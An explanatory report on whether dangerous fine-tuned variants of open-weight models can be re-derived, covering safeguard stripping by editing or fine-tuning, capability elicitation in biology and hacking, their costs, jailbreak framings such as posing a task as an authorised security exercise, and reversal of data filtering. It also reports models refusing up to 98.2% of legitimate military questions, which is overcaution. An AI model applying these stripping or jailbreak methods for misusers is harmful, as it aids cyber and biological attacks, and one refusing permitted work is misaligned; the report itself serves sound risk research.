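# Re-derivability as a criterion for restricting access to dangerous fine-tuned model variants

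## What does it mean that a dangerous model variant can be re-derived?

A dangerous model variant is a modified AI model that gives more help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon, than the model it came from. It can be re-derived if someone other than its makers could produce an equivalent from material that is already public. Safety researchers build dangerous variants on purpose, to learn how much harm a model could do if misused, and must then decide who else may have them. If the researchers started from a model that is free to download, other people may be able to make an equivalent variant, which makes it less clear what restricting access achieves.

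### Why the holder of a model can change its safeguards

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine the strength of the connections inside it. Developers train a model by repeatedly running examples through it and adjusting the weights. Most of the computing goes into pre-training, which uses huge quantities of text. Fine-tuning comes later and uses less data, either to fit the model to a task or to change how it behaves. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights that is ready to run.

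With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private and people use the model through an app or an API. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that open-weight models are often not fully open source, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

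The developer of a closed model can put filters around it, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. These controls don't work once a model has been downloaded, because whoever runs it on their own machine can leave out the filters, and the developer can't monitor their use or cut them off. Refusals are a little harder to remove because they are trained into the weights, but a user who has the weights can remove them through further training or direct edits. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can only hope to make removing them onerous. A model's tamper resistance is how much further training or editing its safeguards withstand before they fail.

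A developer also cannot take back a release, because copies stay on other people's disks. Hosting sites can remove a model from their pages, and Bengio and colleagues think this hinders casual misusers.

### Two kinds of dangerous variant

A variant is a modified version of a model, made by further training or by editing its weights. Most are harmless, such as open models adapted to minority languages or to medical note-taking. The dangerous ones come in two kinds, and OpenAI made an example of each from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025.

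A safeguard-stripped variant no longer refuses harmful requests but has no new capabilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's version, which refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts and kept the original model's scores on a test of graduate-level science questions.

A capability-elicited variant has been further trained to perform as well as possible in a dangerous domain. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training in biology and, separately, in hacking. The biology variant improved on many tests but still fell short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. The hacking variant hardly improved at all. "Capability-elicited" therefore describes the aim of the training, and a variant described this way may be little more dangerous than the original model. Part of the biology gain also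 came from the model no longer refusing, so comparing test scores before and after training mixes added capability with fewer refusals unless someone separately measures a version with only the refusals removed.

The main reason to make a dangerous model variant is worst-case testing. Wallace and colleagues object that developers used to estimate the danger of an open release from how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which is poor evidence of what a determined attacker could turn it into. They tried to build what such an attacker would build and compared the result with models that people could already use. Their findings informed OpenAI's decision to publish the weights of gpt-oss. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes this kind of test as a crucial step before an open-weight release. It is still rare,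 and Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported it.

Researchers also need dangerous variants to study defences. A team that claims to have built tamper-resistant safeguards has to show what happens when someone tampers with them, and every successful attack produces a model without those safeguards. Outside attackers matter because, according to Casper and colleagues, they tend to break defences with much less training than the inventors' results suggest.

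Either kind of study leaves the researchers with a checkpoint and a recipe. The recipe is all or part of the method, settings, code and training data needed to make the variant. OpenAI withheld its checkpoints and published only an outline of the recipe.

### A relation between four things

Whether a variant is re-derivable depends on the variant, the starting model, the person trying, and the date. A variant is re-derivable for a certain person at a certain date if that person could produce an equivalent from the starting model and whatever else they can get by then, with the money, time and effort they can spare. An equivalent is a model that complies about as readily and is about as capable in the dangerous domain, even if its weights differ.

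Arguments about re-derivability can easily leave out who would re-derive the variant. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the people who might misuse an open model into four types. Ordinary users do not modify weights and rely on tools others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine with public software. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build systems around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing on the scale of an AI developer.

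GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows how widely these people differ. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the results of stripping it. This took about 2,200 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and $4,400 of computing, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. DonanımHaber, a Turkish technology site, adds in *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı* that the team had no earlier experience with the technique. That shouldn't be given too much weight, since they were still professionals whose job is to attack AI systems. For a team like theirs, the stripped variant is plainly re-derivable at low cost.

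Suppose someone who has never trained a model tries to make the same variant from the same starting model in the same month. The $4,400 may be their smallest obstacle. They would have to choose a method, get it to work on a very large model, and recognise a failed attempt, so they could not re-derive the variant. They would also struggle to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that running a stripped GLM-5.3 at a workable level takes an enormous amount of computing power. But re-derivation covers only the work of making the variant, and the difficulty of running it would remain even if Anthropic handed over its finished copy.

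The answer can depend just as much on the date. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026 Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. Nobody else could have made a stripped version then without stealing the weights. Once Z.ai published the weights, any competent team could make one. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can also strip a model and re-release it, after which people with no skill can download the result without re-deriving it.

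### Open, matched and unmatched starting models

How far the whole idea applies depends on the starting model, and there are three cases.

When the starting model is open, outsiders begin with the same file as the researchers and only have to do the fine-tuning to get the variant. This is the only case in which the criterion applies fully, because whether someone else could make the variant depends only on the resources fine-tuning takes. OpenAI's variants of gpt-oss have been in this category since OpenAI released the model.

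If the starting model is closed, outsiders cannot re-derive the variant because they don't have the weights, but they may be able to make a substitute from an open model that is nearly as capable. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a closed model called Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to trusted defenders because of its skill at building exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that comparable models had arrived. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has an interest in showing that an open rival is unsafe, but its numbers are fairly specific. ITmedia reports them as 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 against 56 for Mythos Preview, and success on 4% of tasks against 6% on a harder internal test.

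The open model was nearly as capable as the closed one by exploit count. On the harder test it managed two thirds of what the closed model did, though from a small number of successes, and someone who cared about exactly those tasks might not call that nearly as capable. A claim that a substitute exists therefore needs a measurement in the dangerous domain itself, because general ability can mislead. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged an earlier open model, released in June 2026, similar overall to a closed model from the previous December, but similar in hacking to a closed model from February. The open model was thus about six months behind closed models overall and four months behind in hacking.

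Finally, the starting model may be closed and unmatched. An outsider would have to steal the weights or train a comparable model from scratch, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Publishing a variant of such a model amounts to publishing the model itself, and re-derivability is no argument for doing that. A closed model tends not to stay unmatched for long. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, and Mythos Preview was more or less matched after five months. Even five months can be useful, though. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

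Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API. Other people can re-derive a variant made this way only while the developer allows them to fine-tune the model too. Such a variant belongs with the closed cases because the developer can monitor the training and withdraw the service.

### What re-derivation costs

Re-derivation cost is all that someone else must spend to get an equivalent variant. News reports usually give the price of the computing, but there are six components:

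- Compute, meaning the chips and hours that the training or editing takes.
- Data to train on. Wallace and colleagues remark that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has.
- Skill in choosing a method, running it and fixing it when it breaks.
- Failed attempts. OpenAI's team tried several additional ways to raise gpt-oss's hacking scores, and none gained more than four percentage points.
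- Testing, to find out whether the variant really complies and whether its answers are right.
- Time, from the decision to try until a working variant exists.

The resources needed to re-derive a variant don't all increase together. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how much the need for training data would hold people back. Re-deriving a stripped variant takes no new expertise in the dangerous field, so it may require mostly compute and some engineering. A capability-elicited variant requires more of every resource, especially data and testing. How much is needed also depends on how much of the recipe is public, because a good recipe avoids most failed attempts.

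### Access tiers and the two opposing views

An access tier is a level of access to an artifact such as a checkpoint. Developers and researchers have roughly four to choose from:

- Public download: anyone can take a copy and keep it.
- Approved download: people whom the makers have vetted receive a copy.
- Controlled access: vetted people use the variant on machines that the makers control, and never hold the weights.
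- Makers only: nobody outside the original team uses it.

The recipe can have a different tier from the checkpoint, as it did at OpenAI. Arguments about the right tier rely on three more terms. Uplift is how much an artifact or piece of information increases a person's ability to cause harm. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools and models, which are the baseline.

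On one view, restricting a re-derivable variant adds little safety. People capable of serious misuse can make an equivalent from the public weights, so the restriction mainly limits other researchers.

The opposing view is that the recipe, the saved compute and the tested checkpoint are themselves uplift. Many people who would misuse a variant could not or would not make one themselves, and one public copy is enough to supply them all.

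## What does it cost to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model?

In 2026, stripping the safeguards from one of the largest open-weight models cost a professional team a few thousand dollars in computing. Doing the same to a small model costs almost nothing, because public software now automates most of the process.

There are two main ways to remove the safeguards. One is to train the model further on a small set of harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The other, which the press calls abliteration, is to edit the weights directly to suppress refusals. Refusal training stops a model from sharing its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place, so either method only has to remove the refusals.

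The table compares results for GLM-5.3 with those for Llama-3, Meta's family of open models. The GLM-5.3 figures come from Anthropic's study, as reported in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). Vonk is a blogger who usually argues for running models on one's own machine. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives GLM-5.3's size in parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. The Llama figures come from *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI.

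| Model and size | Method | Compute, money or data | Refusals before | Refusals after | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, about 700 billion parameters (Vonk) | Editing weights | About 2,200 GPU hours, $4,400 | Over 90% | 2–12% | None on science questions |
| Llama-3, 1 to 405 billion parameters (Dombrowski and colleagues) | Further training | 51 examples | Over 95% at most sizes | As low as 5%, over both methods | 10–30 points on trivia answers |
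| Llama-3, 1 to 70 billion parameters (Dombrowski and colleagues) | Editing weights | No training | Over 95% at most sizes | As low as 5%, over both methods | Almost none on trivia answers |

### The bill for GLM-5.3

Most of the cost seems to have come from the Anthropic team's inexperience with the technique. According to Vonk, Anthropic estimates in a footnote that a practiced team would need closer to 600 GPU hours, or about $1,200. If that is right, nearly three quarters of the 2,200 GPU hours went to learning and failed attempts that a good recipe might have avoided. On a single machine with eight chips running continuously, 2,200 GPU hours takes eleven and a half days and 600 takes about three.

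The dollar figures cover only computing, at $2 per GPU hour. Tom's Hardware found a suitable chip, Nvidia's H200, renting for $3.79 an hour, and at that rate the computing would cost about $8,300. Wages would be extra, and for a company they could easily exceed the cost of renting the chips.

Tom's Hardware reports that the 2,200 hours were spent on GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model in the same family, while Vonk and ITmedia report that they were spent on GLM-5.3 itself. If Tom's Hardware is right, stripping the full model's safeguards probably cost more. The difference matters little, because a criminal group with some money could afford even several times as much.

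Press reports also differ on the stripped model's refusal rate, but these differences are easier to reconcile. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that refusals fell to around 3% and 2% on two of Anthropic's three sets of harmful requests. Vonk gives a range of 2% to 12%, and Tom's Hardware gives a single figure of 6%. All three reports are consistent if the rate on the third set was 12% and the 6% is an average.

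Other people did the same work quickly. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights, which KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) says were published on August 28. Kumari reports that several developers had released modified versions within days. Z.ai said it had used the two-week wait for safety evaluation and hardening, but any hardening didn't delay these developers for long.

### Why stripping a larger model yields more

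Dombrowski and colleagues set out to measure how much danger a model's refusals conceal. They gave each model two tests. The first was a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, with questions harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The second was a set of openly dangerous questions, and here they counted how often the model complied. They then multiplied the two results:

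effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference in this score between the stripped model and the original.

Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and stripping the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, so they scored below 0.05 whatever their size. At 95%, the highest compliance rate after stripping, the smallest model would score about 0.52 and the largest about 0.81.

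The gap therefore widens mainly because larger models contain more knowledge. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen-2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Starting scores were low except for one Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which complied fairly often before anyone had tampered with it.

The data needed to re-derive a variant did not grow with the model. The same 51 examples worked for a model with 1 billion parameters and for one with 405 billion. Larger models require more compute and engineering, but someone who can pay for them gets a more dangerous variant from the same small set of examples.

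The exact scores are less reliable than the trend. Random guessing on a test with four options gives 25%, so a model that complied with every request but guessed every answer would still score 0.25. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from helping someone make a weapon. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is too high if models answer dangerous questions less well than harmless ones.

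The models in that study had only ordinary refusal training, but stronger defences have so far not proved much harder to remove. One such defence is "unlearning", which is training meant to erase dangerous knowledge or to make a model resist harmful modification. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. This is a stronger result than the one for Llama, because developers designed unlearning to be hard to undo.

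### Getting the same answers without stripping

A misuser may not need a stripped variant. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique, and only the most successful technique changed the weights. According to Vonk, the model refused a plain malicious request, but it complied with 64% of requests when the researchers presented the task as an authorised security exercise, 92% when they controlled how its reasoning began, and all of them when they used the stripped version.

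Anthropic ran each technique 50 times, so the stripped version beat the best alternative by four runs. That is a small gain for $4,400, at least for this one kind of task. The stripped version is more convenient because it needs no cover story. But someone who wanted help with an attack could get most of that help from the file Z.ai published.

The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describes simulated attacks run by Irregular, an AI security firm. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks and completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once. The refusal rate of over 90% before stripping therefore applies to Anthropic's sets of plainly harmful requests, not to tasks like Irregular's, where there were no refusals to remove.

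Smaller models have the same weakness. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters against tampering that requires no training. Some of their safeguards were designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning, but these still failed against manipulated prompts and interference with the model's internal state while it was running, both of which cost less than fine-tuning. A developer can thus make fine-tuning more expensive and still leave cheaper attacks open.

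A high price for stripping a model's safeguards would not prove that the model was hard to misuse if a well-worded request worked nearly as well. Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Those models are closed, and outsiders can't edit a closed model's weights because they don't have them.

### What automated tools changed

Researchers had already undone the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 by 2023, but people now need less technical knowledge to strip a model's safeguards.

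Dombrowski and colleagues released a public package that combines several methods for removing safeguards with tests of whether the model complies and how well it still answers. They meant it for developers who want to check a model before release, but anyone else can use it just as easily.

By 2026 researchers in other fields were using automated tools to remove safeguards. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refuse legitimate questions from soldiers. Some models outright refused as many as 98.2% of the test questions, which were written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The researchers applied an existing tool to a version of gpt-oss-20b adapted for military use. The share of questions the model answered, whether well or badly, rose by 66.5 percentage points.

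Re-deriving a stripped version of a small model now takes almost no skill. The software automates most of the choice of method and settings, and it can run the first tests. A user still needs a suitable computer and enough patience to get the software working. They would also need some knowledge of the dangerous field to judge whether the model's answers are correct, but they would need that with someone else's stripped copy too. Neither study tested the software with novices, so this estimate of the skill required is a judgement about the tools, not a measured result.

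Safeguards are harder to strip from large models. The FAR.AI package could handle models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which ruled out the largest Llama. Dombrowski and colleagues had to write separate code to fine-tune a compressed copy of it, and they couldn't get the editing method to work on that copy. GLM-5.3 is more than twice the package's size limit. Anyone stripping its safeguards would have had to solve engineering problems that the 2025 software did not solve, which probably accounts for some of Anthropic's 2,200 hours.

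This obstacle may not last. Dombrowski and colleagues thought that, with better support for compressed models, their package could work on models with more than a trillion parameters.

### What it costs to run the largest stripped models

A stripped copy of GLM-5.3 needs the same hardware as the original. KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary desktop computer has. Even that requires heavy compression. A model with 700 billion parameters takes up about 700 GB at one byte per parameter, so fitting it into 217 GB leaves about two and a half bits for each, and compression on that scale usually makes a model somewhat worse. (The 306 GB that Tom's Hardware gives for the model at one byte per parameter can't be right for a model of this size.)

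To run the stripped model at a workable speed, Tom's Hardware suggests eight H200 chips, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. It calculates that generating 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422, which is more than Anthropic spent on making the model. Tom's Hardware concludes that running costs may be the biggest hurdle for a malicious user.

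That is probably true for a teenager at home. It is less convincing for an organised group, because a day on such a machine costs only about $730. Vonk describes how an Anthropic researcher left GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. If a stripped copy on rented chips did as well in the same time, the attacker would have paid less than $1,000 for something that used to require an expert. The estimate of $8,422 also assumes that the machine produces a single, fairly slow stream of text. Such machines normally serve many requests at once, which makes each token much cheaper.

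The smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, costs much less to run. In another of Anthropic's sessions, it worked for eight hours and turned a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working chain of exploits. This would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices. An attacker using a copy of Flash with its safeguards stripped would have to arrange their own hosting and might pay more, though still far less than for the full model.

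The cost of re-deriving a variant mostly excludes the cost of running it, except for testing. Checking whether the safeguards are gone requires running the model on a fair number of requests, so anyone re-deriving a large variant has to pay for the hardware to run it before they know whether the attempt worked.

### Is the copy equivalent?

An equivalent variant has to match in both compliance and capability, and the evidence on compliance is fairly good. A stripped GLM-5.3 still refused up to 12% of one set of harmful requests, and Tom's Hardware reports 14% for the same team's stripped version of the smaller Flash model. OpenAI's stripped gpt-oss-120b refused almost nothing. These differences seem too small to matter much, since a user who meets an occasional refusal can usually ask again. Anthropic's result of no refusals in 50 runs is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because a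 model that refused 2% of the time would have more than a one-in-three chance of the same result.

It is harder to judge how much capability a model loses when it is stripped. Vonk reports that the stripped GLM-5.3 did no worse on science questions, but those don't test hacking. Multiple-choice scores can also miss a loss. Dombrowski and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama models kept their multiple-choice scores, but the quality of their written answers to harmless trivia questions fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. The loss was smaller in larger models, and editing the weights instead of fine-tuning avoided almost all of it. Anthropic edited a very large model, so its variant probably lost little, but testing how well the model builds exploits before and after stripping would give much better evidence than a science test.

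These results also suggest that public versions of the same model vary in quality. Two people who start from the same file can end up 10 to 30 points apart on ordinary answers because one fine-tuned the model and the other edited it, and a careless attempt could do worse. Vonk describes the people who publish such versions as third parties answerable to no one, and a label on a download page doesn't prove that anybody tested the model. Someone looking for a good version would have to run each one. This takes an evening with a small model, but with GLM-5.3 it means renting eight data-centre chips for every version.

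## What does it cost to train a more dangerous capability into a model?

Training a dangerous capability into a model costs less than $100 in some cases, but a well-funded attacker might spend hundreds of times as much on it as on removing the model's refusals. Unlike a stripped variant, a capability-elicited one has to gain something new, which takes suitable data and often a lot of practice. The training is cheap mainly when the data is already public.

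### The attacker OpenAI assumed

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss describes an expensive method, which Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect data in a dangerous field, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and a large computing budget, "e.g., 7 figures USD in GPU hours". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts its weights based on the score for each attempt. The attacker could not have trained a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could afford a great deal of extra training on top of it.

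The imagined attacker could spend a seven-figure sum. OpenAI did not report the cost of its own training, which may have been much less. At $2 per GPU hour, one million dollars buys 500,000 GPU hours, more than 200 times what Anthropic's team used on GLM-5.3.

Money alone would not buy the whole set-up, because OpenAI used its most effective internal techniques and the same training software it uses for its reasoning models. Of the four types of misuser that Tse and colleagues describe, only the well-resourced actors could clearly match this set-up, though a strong professional team might come close.

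Reinforcement learning also needs more preparation than stripping does. The model makes long attempts at many tasks, sometimes searching the web or running commands, and it learns nothing from an attempt that nobody can score. Someone therefore has to supply tasks in the dangerous field and a reliable way to score the answers.

### The training data

For the biology variant, the team combined public sets of biology and chemistry questions with internal ones, including a set on practical laboratory know-how that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. They used o3, a closed OpenAI model, to generate exercises in finding errors in laboratory protocols. They also added web-browsing tasks from the development of OpenAI's Deep Research product and the data that removes refusals.

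An outsider could download the public questions and probably generate protocol exercises with a current model. The internal sets would be harder to replace because they contain knowledge that specialists had to write down for the purpose.

The hacking variant's training data was simpler. It consisted of 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text, all taken from public competitions. Data was therefore much less of an obstacle in hacking than in biology.

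### The results in biology

OpenAI compared the biology variant with a version of o3 that does not refuse. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. The variant beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge and did worse on all of OpenAI's other internal biology tests.

The variant usually scored slightly higher than the open models it was compared with, which were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese companies. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, slightly beat DeepSeek's model at spotting faults in protocols, and was within the margin of error of all three on long written answers about biological threats. It did clearly better than all three on questions about protocols that scientists had used themselves and that were not online, but the extra training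 can't explain that lead because the original gpt-oss had it too.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the variant did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The other two open models came out too late for SecureBio to include.

The released gpt-oss refused every written question about biological threats, so it scored zero. After the extra training, it scored above the human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and to browsing. Removing refusals is cheap, and gpt-oss could already use a browser before the extra training, though less well. An outsider could therefore probably get a fair part of the biology variant's scores for much less than seven figures. Getting the rest would require the expert data and the training infrastructure.

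### The results in hacking

On professional-level challenges, the hacking variant scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the hacking tests. OpenAI also tried the models on five simulated computer networks, four of which it rated easy, and no model solved any of them without hints.

Removing refusals and adding browsing had helped in biology but did not help with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses in managing time, using tools and sticking with promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily on this kind of independent work before release, and a few hundred hacking puzzles added little.

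Repeated attempts could partly make up for a model's lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimate that a model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

The hacking variant would thus be expensive to re-derive and hardly worth having.

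### Was the comparison fair?

Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same training, and they acknowledge that their results therefore underestimate what those models could do at worst. If an attacker trained DeepSeek's model the same way, its scores would probably rise too, and a lead of 3 to 5 points could shrink or disappear.

This error was on the cautious side for the decision to release gpt-oss, because it made the model look like a bigger advance on existing open models than it was. OpenAI still judged the advance small. But the study doesn't show how dangerous open models in general could become, because it estimates the worst case for only one of them.

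The right baseline also depends on who wants the variant. People who cannot train models would otherwise use a rival model as published, so OpenAI's comparison with such models is the right one for them. A finished copy of the biology variant would have given them a small improvement. A team that could do the training itself would apply it to the best open model, so its baseline is a rival model with the same extra training, which OpenAI did not build.

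OpenAI probably underestimated gpt-oss as well, because its training sets were small, its tools were basic, and it did not test whether restoring the biology documents it had filtered out of pre-training would help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the general point that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Some of OpenAI's tests also had margins of error several points wide, so a lead of 3 to 5 points is weak evidence in either direction.

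### What OpenAI released

When OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss but withhold the variants, it gave more weight than before to marginal risk, and concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what people already had. Wallace and colleagues warn that if developers apply this test to release after release, each model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, but the risk can still reach a high level.

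They also considered whether their paper would help attackers, and decided that it would not help enough to outweigh the benefits of openness, since it describes the training only in general terms. Someone who wanted the biology variant would still have to build the data sets, find workable settings and pay for the runs. However, an attacker would learn from the paper that a capable team had tried hard with the hacking variant and got almost nowhere, which could save the attacker some effort.

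### Open models since gpt-oss

For hacking, waiting for a better open model may be more effective than training an existing one. In 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, the open model most capable at hacking in June 2026, and 28.5 for the leading American models. An attacker who switched from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 would have gained six steps without training anything.

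Refusals may matter less in newer open models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in hacking and biology, and the model refused none of the tasks it received in either field. Removing refusals, one of the two main sources of the biology gains in OpenAI's study, would have added nothing on these tasks.

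These scores don't show how much a determined team could add to a 2026 model through further training. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 comes closer because it changed the weights, but only to remove refusals. The gpt-oss figures are a poor guide to what malicious fine-tuning would add to newer models. The gains could be larger, because newer models are better at the long independent tasks that gpt-oss kept failing, or smaller, because developers now do more of the same kind of training themselves.

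### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can make a capability-elicited variant more expensive to train by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the original model. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss, filtering hazardous material from the pre-training data and roughly halving the amount taken from several biology-related sources. The halving seems to have achieved little. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

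In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered more strictly. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and, for some of them, excluded documents on biology with possible weapons uses from the data. The strictest filter removed more than 8% of all documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On biology questions related to weapons, they did no better than chance when they were not given a list of possible answers.

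The researchers then tried to train the knowledge back in by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but the filtered models resisted throughout. The best defences added after pre-training had withstood less than a tenth as much training. One of those defences failed after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which left the filtered models as ignorant of biology as before.

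Filtering pre-training data seems to become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. For their largest models, the filter made learning medicine take 7,000 times as much compute. This figure applies only to pre-training, and undoing the filter's effect afterwards might take far less compute.

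### What it takes to restore the knowledge

Counting only computing, even the attack in *Deep Ignorance* was cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one full run took about ten GPU hours, or $50. It describes this as enough to reverse the filter, whereas *Deep Ignorance* describes its models as still resistant at that point. Even if *Deep Ignorance* is right and $50 is not enough, a run ten times as long would cost only about $500.

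O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more, but they think the real obstacle may be the data. Their attack used an existing collection of about 24,000 documents. The project that produced it, along with related collections and tests, cost more than $200,000. They suggest that an attacker might need experts and tens of thousands of dollars to assemble something comparable. Truly dangerous material could be even harder to collect, since the existing set is a fairly harmless proxy.

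This guess is reasonable, but nobody has properly tested it. O'Brien and colleagues say that the relationship between the effort put into such a data set and the success of training on it is not well understood. A rough collection of public papers might work nearly as well as a data set built by experts, which would make the capability much easier to train into a model.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in its prompt, and more thorough filtering would not fix this. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions they could not otherwise have answered, so a model with a search tool may be able to look up what was filtered out. They add that such a model offers limited uplift, because a person could use the search tool directly. A second defence, added after pre-training, made the models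 worse at using supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

Filtering also works poorly against bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies. Even for facts, their evidence is limited to multiple-choice biology questions and to models much weaker than others of their size.

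### Evo 2 and other biological models

The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) trained viral data back in using 28.9 GPU hours, which would cost about $116 at $4 an hour. They compared the model's ranking of the effects of mutations in human viruses with laboratory results, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The score rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out such data. A score of 0.164 is a weak correlation, and Wei and colleagues say that malicious users could not readily exploit the model's current capabilities.

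The skill required may be falling faster than the price of computing. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on withheld viral data, which took an expert several weeks. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report that Lukosiute repeated the work over a weekend in March 2026 for about $760. She had no background in biology and relied on Claude Code, an AI system that writes and runs software.

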